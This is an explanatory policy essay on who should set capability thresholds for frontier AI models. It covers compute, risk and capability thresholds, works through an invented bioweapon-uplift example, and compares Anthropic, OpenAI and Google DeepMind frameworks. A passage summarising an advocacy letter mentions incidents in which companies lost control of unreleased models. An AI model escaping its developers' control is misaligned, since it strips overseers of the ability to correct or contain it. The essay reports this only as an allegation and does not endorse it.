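# Who should set AI capability thresholds: developers, regulators or the public

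## What a capability threshold is and what has to be decided to write one

A capability threshold is a specified ability that, once an artificial intelligence (AI) model reaches it, triggers a set action by the model's developer. The ability might be guiding a novice through making a biological weapon, and the action might be tighter security, a restricted release or a halt to training. AI companies began publishing such thresholds in late 2023, and lawmakers in Europe and the United States have since written laws that rely on them. Who should write the thresholds is now disputed, because most of the people a dangerous model could hurt have no part in building it.

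These thresholds concern frontier models. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, defines frontier models as the most advanced and capable models at a given time. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, defines them more precisely as models that outperform every model that has been in wide use for at least a year. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses a similar one-year margin and also applies it to systems, meaning a model together with the software around it. Under these definitions, a model can stop being a frontier model without changing, because newer models overtake it.

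A safety framework is the document in which a developer publishes its thresholds, tests and safeguards. Safeguards are measures that reduce the risk from a model, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring how customers use it, and protecting its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft. Companies give their frameworks various titles, and *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve of them. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), the frameworks add a layer of scrutiny for the most severe, large-scale risks, including risks from abilities that no model yet has.

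### Compute, risk and capability thresholds

A compute threshold is an amount of computation used in training above which legal duties apply to a model or its developer. It is usually measured in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold at 10²⁵ operations, and California's law on frontier models sets one at 10²⁶, according to the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. Compute thresholds are practical because a developer knows roughly how much computation a training run will take before it starts, and can report the figure without testing the model.

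The weakness of a computation threshold is that it measures an input to training rather than the capability of the resulting model. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, when the EU drafted its Act, pre-training, the first stage of training, took up 90 to 99 per cent of the total computation, and more of it reliably produced a stronger model. Developers now get much of their progress from later stages of training and from distillation, in which one model learns from the outputs of another. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, said in December 2026 that most of that year's Claude models had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported his remarks in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), along with Anthropic's recommendation of a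 10²⁵ line for large developers. A lower line covers more models, however. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ by the end of 2028, most of them presumably well behind the frontier. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) therefore uses computation as a first filter. Models that cross the line are subject to notification and testing, and the test results inform the choice of safeguards.

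A newer proposal still uses a simple number but measures it from the model itself. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that companies set limits on pretraining loss, a score for how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. They would cross each limit only once their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a matching milestone. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea on Anthropic's behalf but noted that loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to write code and solve science problems.

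A risk threshold is a stated amount of risk, in probability and severity of harm, above which a model is unacceptable. For example, a rule might be that no model may add more than 100 expected deaths a year from biological attacks. Such a rule addresses the harm people fear and allows comparison with other dangerous technologies, some of which, including nuclear power, already have numerical goals. But the risk is hard to estimate. In a discussion that the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, summarised in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, some participants pointed to the limited record of past incidents and the wide range of uses of a general-purpose model. Others replied that the nuclear industry was also new when people there began to discuss thresholds.

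Capability thresholds are more closely linked to the hazard than compute thresholds, and developers can currently measure capabilities more easily than risk, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). The brief acknowledges that capability thresholds can miss the context of use. An ability that is harmless while access to a model is restricted may be dangerous once anyone can download the model. Vague wording is another problem. Many thresholds depend on uplift, which is how much a model raises a person's chance of causing a harm compared with the tools already available. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) singles out the phrase "meaningful uplift", which identifies the right danger but includes no number that would allow consistent enforcement.

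### From an accepted risk to a capability

Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung (2024), in a paper on risk thresholds for frontier AI, proposed a way to combine the two approaches. They observed that companies did not seem to decide how much harm they would accept, and at what likelihood, before starting a large training run or releasing a model. Companies had limits, but stated them as capabilities. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung recommend that a company first set a risk threshold, then use a model of how the harm would occur to identify the capability level at which an AI model would exceed that risk. The company would then rely mainly on this capability threshold in its decisions about training and release.

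Koessler and her co-authors base decisions on capability thresholds, even though risk thresholds are better founded. Nobody can yet reliably estimate the risk from a particular model, but a developer can test what the model can do. They would give risk thresholds a more direct role if the estimates improved. Their arrangement also lets somebody make the difficult risk estimate in advance, instead of repeating it for each model in the weeks before launch.

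Deriving a capability threshold from a risk model puts the assumptions in writing, where other people can challenge them. The threshold still depends on an estimate, and a bad risk model produces a bad threshold, however well the developer tests for it.

### The six decisions

Anyone who writes a capability threshold makes six decisions, even if the final wording includes only one or two. A threshold meant to keep an AI model from helping someone start a deadly outbreak can illustrate all six.

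Whoever writes a threshold has to choose which harms it covers. Deaths surely count, but the writer must also decide whether to include illness, economic damage and attacks by governments, which have their own laboratories. The minimum harm also varies widely. California's law starts at more than 50 deaths, while one company's definition of severe harm starts at thousands. Here the harm will be deaths from attacks by individuals and small groups.

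The next decision is tolerance, or how much added risk is acceptable. Zero is hardly an option, because a model that teaches biology well will help a would-be attacker at least slightly. Developers tend to leave this decision unstated. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's framework 16 per cent for its risk tolerance because the company had defined severe harm without setting a maximum risk or tying the definition to its capability thresholds. Tolerance also needs a baseline from which to measure added risk. If a rule lets each model add 100 expected deaths a year to those caused by tools already on the market, five successive releases could add 500 without any developer breaking the rule.

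The capability is the ability that signals the risk. For the outbreak, it could be the ability to guide a person with basic training in biology through the production of a known pathogen. Someone else writing the threshold might worry more about help for experts who want to design a new pathogen. Models may not gain both abilities at the same time, so a threshold for one is a poor guard against the other.

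The author then needs a test to show whether a model has the ability. Written questions are cheap but measure only knowledge. Specialists can try to extract dangerous help from the model. The most informative test, and the slowest, is a trial in which novices attempt harmless laboratory tasks, half with the model and half without. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) found that existing tests concentrate on planning an attack, and that there is no agreed test for the later stages, where the consequences could be greatest. It also quotes Anthropic's admission about its own lower biological threshold: "it is hard to be confident regarding whether a model passes this threshold".

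Even a good test can make a model look less capable than it is if the tester stops too early. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a simulated attack on a computer network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it until the testers allowed the use of at least 30 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

The consequence is what must happen when a model passes the test. In the outbreak case, the developer might have to delay public release until it has shown that the model's safeguards stop most attackers. A stricter rule would stop further training. Anterola and colleagues report that nine of the twelve frameworks in METR's survey set conditions for halting deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development.

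The last thing to decide is who may change or waive the threshold. If a model crosses it a week before launch, someone may conclude, perhaps correctly, that the threshold was badly worded and the model is safe. The threshold binds the developer only to the extent that the power to act on that conclusion lies outside the launch team, or at least that using it leaves a public record.

### A worked example

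The outbreak case can now carry some figures. All of them are invented. Suppose that each year 100 people attempt an attack, that each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success without AI, and that a success kills 100,000 people. Expected harm is the product of the three, the same formula that Anterola and colleagues use:

100 attempts × 1/100,000 × 100,000 deaths = 100 expected deaths a year.

This is an average. In almost every year nobody dies, and about once in a thousand years 100,000 people do.

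If a model multiplies the chance of success by *m* and changes nothing else, expected deaths rise from 100 to 100 × *m* a year, an increase of 100 × (*m* − 1). If whoever sets the threshold accepts 10 extra expected deaths a year, *m* can be at most 1.1. The limit is 2 for 100 extra deaths and 11 for 1,000.

To translate a limit of 2 into an ability, the author needs an account of the steps in an attack. Suppose there are five, and a novice who has managed the earlier ones has a 1 in 10 chance at each. Multiplied together, these give the 1 in 100,000. A model that raises the chance at a single step from 10 to 20 per cent doubles the overall chance, which is exactly the limit. A model that raises every step from 10 to 12 per cent shows a smaller gain in any one test, but it multiplies the overall chance by about 2.5 and exceeds the limit. A threshold that covers only one step would therefore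 miss the more dangerous model.

A lower tolerance also makes the threshold harder to test. At the usual statistical standards, a trial needs about 200 people in each group to tell a 10 per cent success rate from a 20 per cent one. It needs about 15,000 in each group to tell 10 per cent from 11, as the limit of 1.1 would require. Nobody will run a trial that large, so an author who accepts only 10 extra deaths must rely on indirect evidence and a wide margin of safety.

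Safeguards also change the calculation. A model that multiplied the chance of success by 11 would add 1,000 expected deaths if every attacker could use it, but 100 if safeguards stopped nine in ten attackers from using it. Even a model that did not make attackers more skilled would use up an allowance of 100 expected deaths by itself if it led twice as many people to try.

So far everyone has agreed on the facts. If some experts instead estimate 1,000 attempts a year, expected deaths without AI rise to 1,000, and the same model causes ten times as many extra deaths. With 100 extra deaths accepted, the limit falls from 2 to 1.1.

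| Attempts per year | Limit on *m* if 10 extra deaths are acceptable | If 100 are | If 1,000 are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.1 | 2 | 11 |
| 1,000 | 1.01 | 1.1 | 2 |

Two authors reach the same limit of 1.1, one by accepting few deaths and assuming few attackers, the other by accepting ten times as many deaths and assuming ten times as many attackers. A reader who sees only the threshold cannot tell which author wrote it, or whether a critic who wants a different number disputes the author's moral judgment or factual assumptions. Real thresholds have the further problem that the facts are poorly known. When Anterola and colleagues applied the formula to biological weapons, they concluded that the evidence was too thin to support any number.

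Risk management has long separated the two kinds of question. The standard process has one stage for estimating the likelihood and consequences of a risk and another for judging whether the risk is acceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) applies this process to AI. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) likewise puts the choice of an acceptable failure rate in a separate stage before the engineering.

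Of the six decisions, harm and tolerance are mainly value judgements. Capability and test are mainly estimates of fact, although the author also makes a value judgement in deciding whether a false alarm is worse than a missed danger. Consequence and revision require both knowledge of what safeguards can do and a view about who should bear the burden of a mistake. Better intelligence might one day show whether 100 or 1,000 people a year attempt an attack, but it can't show whether 10 or 1,000 extra deaths are acceptable. A capability threshold combines the two kinds of judgement in one sentence, though they may call for different authors.

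## The objection that developers have no right to set their own thresholds

When developers wrote the first capability thresholds, they estimated what their models could do and judged how much harm other people should put up with. Critics object that developers had no right to make the second judgement. Their objection is about legitimacy, the right to make a decision that binds or endangers others, rather than the skill to make it well. A surgeon may know better than anyone whether an operation is worth the risk, but still needs the patient's consent.

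### The argument in steps

1. How much added risk is tolerable is a value judgement, which evidence can inform but cannot settle.
2. The risk from a frontier model falls largely on people who never agreed to it.
3. Those who gain from taking a risk should not alone decide how much of it other people bear.
4. Developers gain from training and releasing frontier models.
5. Developers therefore lack the standing to set the tolerable risk by themselves.

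Disagreements among regulators are good evidence that how much risk to tolerate is a value judgement. Koessler et al. cite a comparison of official limits on the yearly probability of accidents that kill 1,000 people. British rules on transporting dangerous substances allow one in a million, while Swiss rules for fixed installations and tunnels allow one in 100 billion. The activities differ, but it is hard to think of a factual difference that would justify a 100,000-fold gap. The Dutch nuclear authority also builds an attitude to disaster into its formula. It requires an accident that kills 100 times as many people to be 10,000 times less likely, whereas a rule based only on expected deaths would require it to be 100 times less likely.

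The claim about consent needs more care, because people impose risks on one another without consent all the time, as drivers do on pedestrians. But drivers don't set the speed limit, and most pedestrians also travel by car, so the people who bear the risk mostly share the benefit and have a vote on the rule. A frontier model can injure someone on another continent who has never used it. It may also bring that person new medicines, which would be a reason to consent but doesn't show that anyone asked them.

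The word "alone" matters because without it the principle would disqualify nearly everyone, including users who like the product and governments that tax the profits. Developers may still advise, propose and argue, so long as somebody else shares the decision. Ordinary corporate risk management doesn't give anybody else a share in that decision. One standard technique that Ziosi and colleagues describe, risk-bearing capacity, measures how much risk an organisation can take without jeopardising its own stability or long-term goals. That suits a bank deciding how much to lend. If an AI company applied it to an outbreak, the deaths would count only to the extent that they damaged the company.

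### Badly set and unenforced thresholds

Critics often add that companies set their thresholds badly and that nobody enforces them. There is good evidence for both complaints. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the organisation SaferAI scored twelve frameworks against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8 to 34 per cent. The assessors found phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" attached to steps as serious as pausing development, and they often couldn't tell who had the final say.

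Suppose a company fixed the flaws in its threshold. It states a tolerance of 100 expected deaths a year, derives a capability from it, publishes the reasoning and hires excellent specialists to run the tests. The threshold is now well made, but the company still chose the 100. A law that punishes the company for breaking its own framework, as California's does with fines of up to $1 million, would require it to keep its promise but would still let it decide what to promise. The right to set a threshold is also separate from how well it is set or enforced. An elected parliament might pick a foolish number, or fail to enforce a sensible one, without losing its right to choose.

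One of SaferAI's findings does concern developers' right to set their own thresholds. None of the twelve companies documented how it had arrived at its risk tolerance, and almost all scored zero for seeking outside guidance or public input on it. A company that had consulted widely could at least answer that it hadn't decided alone, but hardly any could say so on the published record of December 2025.

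### Where the argument comes from

Researchers had worked out most of this argument before anyone built a frontier model. In *Acceptable Risk*, a book from the early 1980s, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and four co-authors examined the usual ways of deciding how much risk is acceptable: trusting professionals, copying the levels of risk that people already live with, and formal calculations such as cost-benefit analysis. They found that every method involves value judgements. They also held that people accept options rather than risks alone. Because each option comes with benefits and alternatives as well as a risk, the same risk can be reasonable in one choice and outrageous in another. On this view, a company that calls some level of biological risk tolerable has compared options on everyone's behalf, and it may have left some out, such as releasing the model a year later.

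The philosopher Richard Rudner had already extended the point from values to facts, in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, he argued, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We need more confidence that a drug is free of a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk, meaning the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Heather Douglas revived it in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). Using studies of the pollutant dioxin, she showed that researchers make such choices early on, for instance when they classify an ambiguous tumour on a slide of rat liver.

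A test for a capability threshold involves the same choice. At the usual statistical standards, the outbreak trial with 200 people in each group would miss a real doubling of the success rate one time in five and falsely report an increase one time in 40. Those standards suit research in which false discoveries are considered worse than missed ones. Someone more worried about missing a weapon could interpret the same trial by a standard that would miss the doubling only one time in 20 but raise a false alarm about one time in eight. No further experiment would show which standard is right. Another philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, had replied to Rudner that scientists could report probabilities and let others decide whether to accept a hypothesis. Evaluators could sensibly do the same, but somebody must still turn the probability into a yes or a no, because a threshold either triggers an action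 or doesn't.

If collecting evidence involves value judgments, the people affected have a reason to take part at that stage. A committee of the US National Research Council drew this conclusion in *Understanding Risk* (1996). A 1983 report from the council had advised public agencies to keep the scientific assessment of a risk separate from decisions about managing it. The 1996 committee still wanted rigorous analysis, but it asked agencies to involve interested and affected people from the beginning, including in the choice of which harms to study. It described the process as a combination of analysis and deliberation.

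Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten applied similar ideas to research itself in *Developing a framework for responsible innovation* (2013). The framework's four dimensions are anticipation, reflexivity, responsiveness and inclusion, which means bringing the public and other outsiders into decisions about new technology. Their main case was SPICE, a British project on cooling the climate by putting particles into the upper atmosphere. The team planned to test a tethered balloon and a hose that would spray only water. The physical danger was tiny, but the research funders still made the test depend on an independent panel, which asked, among other things, how the team would find out what the public thought. The funders postponed the test, and the project later cancelled it.

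### The objection to AI developers

Koessler and her co-authors applied the argument to frontier AI in 2024. They wrote that developers already settle the hard questions, such as how much to value a human life or how cautious to be under uncertainty, but do so implicitly each time they train or release a model. Koessler and her co-authors consider regulators "the most legitimate actors" to define risk thresholds. They also think regulators have better incentives, because the harm would fall on people outside the company. For this point they draw on a 2012 article by Eirik Abrahamsen and Terje Aven on why the authorities, and not industry, need to define how much risk is acceptable. Ideally, they argue, regulators would set the limits, but companies should start setting them now and do so until regulators take over.

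*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion because the people at risk live in such different circumstances. Damage to infrastructure that a rich country could afford to repair might be a catastrophe in a poorer one, so one industry's appetite for risk is a poor guide to what everyone can bear.

By September 2026, twenty organisations, including Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Future of Life Institute, and five individuals had written to the US Senate's majority and minority leaders about who should set the rules. Their letter, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), asked that any federal law empower "the government, not AI companies" to set mandatory safety standards, require independent audits and let states go further. The reasons they gave were mostly about companies' conduct.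 They said companies had released products that endangered users and hadn't been fully open about incidents in which they lost control of unreleased models. An AI company that had done neither could reply that the charge doesn't apply to it. The letter therefore makes the demand that follows from the legitimacy argument, but supports it mainly with the complaints about bad and unenforced rules.

Dave Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) relies much less on bad behaviour. It responds to *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that developers give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits with government support, and that governments seek an arrangement with China. Karpf accepts that Amodei's worry is sincere, but thinks it is a mistake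 to let the industry shape the rules that govern it, because commercial interest distorts good intentions in predictable ways. He also notes that the proposals all benefit Anthropic. Because his objection does not assume bad faith, it would apply to any developer.

Karpf also attacks the plan for embedded evaluators, but his complaint there is about enforcement. Amodei had compared the evaluators to bank supervisors, and Karpf replies that bank supervision works because the government requires it. He asks who would pay evaluators who sit beside Anthropic's staff and could earn several times as much by joining them. He expects something closer to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed. A government could solve this by employing the evaluators itself, but they would still be checking the company against a threshold the company had set.

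Karpf is less fair when he says that Amodei wants the industry trusted to regulate itself, since Amodei's September essay calls on governments to require embedded evaluators at every frontier company. In November, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation built on five principles in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. According to the commentator Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0*, these would put capability thresholds under a qualified agency and let the government block a training run. OpenAI's leaders published an essay the same day calling for shared limits on AI capability but, Parekh notes, gave the government no role in them. So the head of one leading developer has accepted much of the objection's conclusion, while OpenAI has yet to say who would set the limits.

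### Replies on the developers' behalf

**Developers have the relevant knowledge.** A developer can watch an ability emerge during training, before anyone outside has used the model, and can see how customers misuse models already on sale. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) mostly argues for limits on what AI providers may decide for the businesses that use their models, but it concedes that providers often need strong authority over catastrophic risks, because nobody else can observe the warning signs in time. If developers had to wait for permission to act on those signs, the delay could be deadly.

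This is a strong argument for letting a developer halt a release. Halting may deprive people of benefits, but it doesn't expose them to a new danger, so the developer hardly needs their consent. The same knowledge doesn't give the developer the right to go ahead. Developers also lack some of the relevant facts. Koessler and her co-authors point out that companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have intelligence about attackers and society's weak points. The limit in the hypothetical outbreak example depended heavily on how many people attempt an attack each year, which an intelligence service is better placed to estimate than an AI company.

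Only the practical part of this reply holds up. An outsider who sets a threshold depends on the developer's measurements, and a company facing a strict limit gains by reporting low ones. Koessler and her co-authors suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that different assessors estimate separate stages of an attack, which makes it harder for a company to skew the total in its favour.

Legal thresholds can quickly become outdated. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, a talking tree who needs a whole day to greet another tree. He writes that in four years, AI models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. A legislature that sets a threshold while AI is changing this quickly may restrict a harmless ability and miss a dangerous one that nobody had thought of, whereas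 developers can rewrite a framework in weeks.

Some parts of a threshold need updating more often than others, though. A biology test may be useless within a year, but a limit on expected deaths need not change when the models do. Under US Federal Aviation Administration guidance from 1988, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should not occur more than once in a billion flight-hours, and Ziosi and colleagues still cite that figure as the industry's criterion in 2026. When the agency simplified its rules for rocket launches in 2016, it replaced three limits of 30 in a million with a single limit of 100 in a million, which changed the procedure but left the tolerated risk roughly the same. A public body could therefore set the tolerated risk and leave the tests to people who can update them monthly.

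That division doesn't remove the need for speed, because new kinds of harm will appear too. In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues proposed that many parties write safety standards together through a process designed for quick revision. Several contributors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, although they note that a contributor's name on the paper doesn't commit an employer to its views. They called self-regulation an important first step that was unlikely to be enough.

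**A voluntary limit only adds to the law.** On this view, a threshold is a promise to be more careful than anyone requires. A company needs no public mandate to make that promise, just as a restaurant needs none to keep its kitchen cleaner than the inspector demands. If the company withdrew its framework, the public would be less safe and would have no more say over AI development.

This reply succeeds against anyone who thinks companies should publish no thresholds, but it doesn't show that companies should have the final say over them. A threshold also permits the release of models that stay below it, and the public bears the remaining risk. The restaurant comparison depends on an inspector already setting a minimum, but where the law leaves the threshold to the developer, the voluntary one is the only one.

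Voluntary limits also tend to become norms. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggests that industry-led frameworks with explicit thresholds based on measured capabilities may help companies reach a consensus. Their agreement would be useful evidence of what is feasible, but these are the same companies whose right to set thresholds is in question. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) uses the phrase "power without recognized authorship" for the general pattern of private firms setting norms at massive scale outside the channels that the public recognises as conferring authority.

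One reply to this objection is that engineers already set safety margins without a public vote. Professional committees write the safety factors for bridges into codes, and the public uses the bridges without complaint. On this view, if that is legitimate, an AI company's specialists should be able to set a margin for their own product.

In the most dangerous industries, however, a public authority publishes the risk limits that engineers work to. For each plant, British nuclear regulators treat a member of the public's annual risk of death as unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Designers decide how to meet that standard. Governments also adopt bridge codes into building law, and those codes draw on a long record of bridges that stayed up. AI developers have neither a legally adopted code nor a comparable record to draw on.

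The comparison does weaken the objection in one respect, because risk limits often have little democratic backing. Koessler and her co-authors found that most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries, and that few carried out a systematic cost-benefit analysis. Critics who demand a public vote on AI thresholds are asking for something that aviation never had. A fairer demand is that a public body adopt the thresholds openly, give its reasons and be able to change them.

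**Governments have interests too.** A government may want powerful AI for its armed forces or to keep ahead of a rival, and may tolerate more risk to others than a cautious company would. *AIPolitics 29* (Saunders, 2026) reports that in September 2026 President Trump dismissed warnings about AI by saying that whoever wins AI wins, while the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said that the companies were responsible for making it safe. Letting politicians set the thresholds might well make the public less safe if they don't want the job or care most about winning.

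Having a government set the thresholds doesn't settle the matter. Voters and courts can remove or overrule a bad official, which they can't do to a company's directors, but that remedy works only within a country. Someone in Kenya who would die in an outbreak has no vote in Washington or San Francisco, so the premise about consent also counts against a single government. This doesn't restore the developer's claim, because the government's own interest in the decision doesn't make the developer impartial. It is a reason to share the decision more widely, perhaps with a citizens' assembly, a group of residents chosen by lot, which advocates claim can judge acceptable risk.

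### Which of the six decisions the objection covers

The objection applies fully to decisions about which harms to cover and how much risk to tolerate. Whoever lists the harms decides whose injuries count, and the companies whose frameworks SaferAI assessed mostly gave no reasons for leaving a risk out. Cohere did explain that it excluded nuclear and radiological weapons because it considered the studies of their likelihood too immature. That may be a fair reading of the research, but whether to guard against a poorly understood catastrophe or wait for better studies is a choice about other people's safety.

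The objection mostly doesn't apply to choosing the capability and the test. Once somebody else has set the tolerated risk, working out which capability would exceed it is a job for people who understand the models and the attacks, including the developer's own staff. The exception, as Rudner's argument shows, is the standard of proof. A public body could state how often a test may miss a dangerous model, just as it states how many deaths are too many, and leave the design of the test to specialists.

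When a model crosses a threshold, the objection applies to how much risk remains, not to how the developer reduces it. The developer can't be the only judge of whether the remaining risk is low enough for release, but it can choose among stronger refusals, closer monitoring and access for fewer users, as long as its choice brings the risk back under the limit.

A developer may tighten its threshold without facing this objection, because doing so exposes other people to less risk. Loosening the threshold, or waiving it for one release, exposes them to more, so the objection applies as it does to the original threshold. When SaferAI assessed the frameworks that OpenAI and Anthropic then had in force, both allowed the company to consider competitors' behaviour in judging whether its safeguards were adequate. Anthropic wrote in its framework that it might lower the safeguards it required if a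 rival reached the same dangerous capability without equivalent ones.

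## Thresholds written by companies and by the Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic dropped that clause when it rewrote its framework in February 2026, but it still takes rivals into account, as do OpenAI and Google DeepMind. All three have published thresholds for biological weapons, which differ in how much help a model must give to cross them and in what the company must then do. Each company makes the final decision itself.

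### Three thresholds for one kind of weapon

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective 8 July, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use a weapon that could do catastrophic damage. The higher threshold concerns new weapons with effects at least as bad as those of COVID-19. A model crosses it if a well-funded team could use the model instead of recruiting one of the few hundred specialists in the world. Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and several recent PhD graduates, and compares the model's help with that of the best AI models of 2023.

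OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two capability levels, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. It reaches Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can operate laboratory equipment to make a threat from start to finish without human help.

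Google DeepMind's threshold, which METR quotes from the third version of the company's framework, refers directly to harm. A model crosses it if it gives people with low to medium resources enough uplift to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. This is the closest of the three to a risk threshold, but the company doesn't quantify "severe".

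The vagueness matters most where a company relies on novices failing. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, points out that readers can't tell whether the High level means enabling 0.01 per cent of novices or all of them. In the invented outbreak example, with 100 attempts a year and 100,000 deaths from each success, a model that let 0.01 per cent of attackers succeed would lead to 1,000 expected deaths a year, and one that let all of them succeed would lead to 10 million. OpenAI's wording would allow it to wait for the second model before treating the threshold as met, though nobody expects it to.

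No company names a test that would settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI runs automated tests with indicative scores, and brings in human experts for slower work when a model does well on them. Google sets alert levels below the threshold so that a model should trigger an alert before it becomes dangerous. Anthropic used to specify its evaluations in advance, but stopped in 2024 because its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. It now says it can't specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, and relies on a written argument instead. This is probably better science, since tests go out of date within months, but it gives outsiders fewer specific commitments to hold the company to.

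The companies' thresholds differ more in their consequences than in their wording. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model at the High level until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and it also requires safeguards during development at the Critical level. Google makes a model generally available only after an internal governance body has accepted a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough to release.

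Anthropic separates what it will do from what it thinks every developer ought to do. At the lower threshold the two are nearly the same, because Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendation. At the higher threshold, it recommends that developers make their models secure even against well-resourced attackers. That would probably require about the level of security that the research institute RAND calls SL4, which should withstand most operations by the most capable states. Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as those for the lower threshold to a wider range of uses, and to advise policymakers about the most worrying threats.

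Anthropic's reason is that one company can't control the total risk. If it paused while others carried on, it argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the world might be less safe. In its earlier framework, apart from a clause about rivals, Anthropic had promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. The new position is more candid and may well be better strategy, but it makes people's protection against the more dangerous capability depend partly on the least careful company. Anthropic accepts this, and writes that it would probably be best for third parties to govern all frontier developers and judge whether their safety arguments are good enough.

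### Who decides inside each company

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who lets a model go ahead | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Leadership, on the advice of an internal Safety Advisory Group; a board committee oversees | Internal governance bodies |
| Who can change the threshold | The board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Leadership, on the advice of the same group | Google itself |
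| Can a rival's conduct loosen the safeguards? | Yes, with the approval of the board and the trust | Yes, on published conditions | Yes, in general terms |
| Outside input | Reviewers for some reports and an annual check of procedure | Expert opinions and outside tests, at OpenAI's discretion | Outside evaluators, at Google's discretion |

Anthropic's staff experts draft a Risk Report every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development and deployment can continue. The officer also interprets the policy. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect most of the board, normally receive the report after the decision. Anthropic needs their approval only when it relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to a danger that rivals'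 models already pose. A careless rival can make a release easier to justify on those grounds.

Anthropic guarantees an external review only if a report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version leaves out information that a safety researcher would need. Its promises to delay its own models also depend on a model being able to automate AI research, and they cover cases where Anthropic has a clear lead or every competitor at that level has strong safety measures. A model that crossed only the higher biological threshold would trigger neither commitment, although the trust can ask for an external review at any time. About once a year, a third party checks whether Anthropic has followed its procedures, but not whether it made the right decisions.

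OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group approves the threat models from which the company derives its thresholds. It also recommends safeguards, but OpenAI's leadership can reject its recommendations. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team the month before (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Either way, outsiders have little say in how the company staffs its testing.

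OpenAI sets the clearest conditions for responding to a rival. According to the Frontier Model Forum, it may adjust its safeguards if another company has verifiably released a similarly capable system without comparable protections. It must first "rigorously confirm" that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must acknowledge the change publicly and remain more protective than the competitor. These limits are sensible, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them. Google is vaguer, warning that its adoption of the framework's protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones, because safeguards lose much of their social value if only some companies use them.

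The companies also keep their own definitions of harm alongside the legal ones. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* for its legal duties in California and the EU, and warned in it that its Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently. Anthropic covers statutory definitions in separate documents and uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning in its own policy.

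Both companies have used their power to revise their frameworks, which requires no one else's permission. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its own three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months because, it said, rushed tests are worse. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its framework after finding that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it still applied the existing framework and designated Astra its first Critical model, which obliged it to add stronger safeguards. So a company may revise its rules for good reasons and may also follow them when they are inconvenient.

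### Who judged the evidence when Anthropic activated ASL-3

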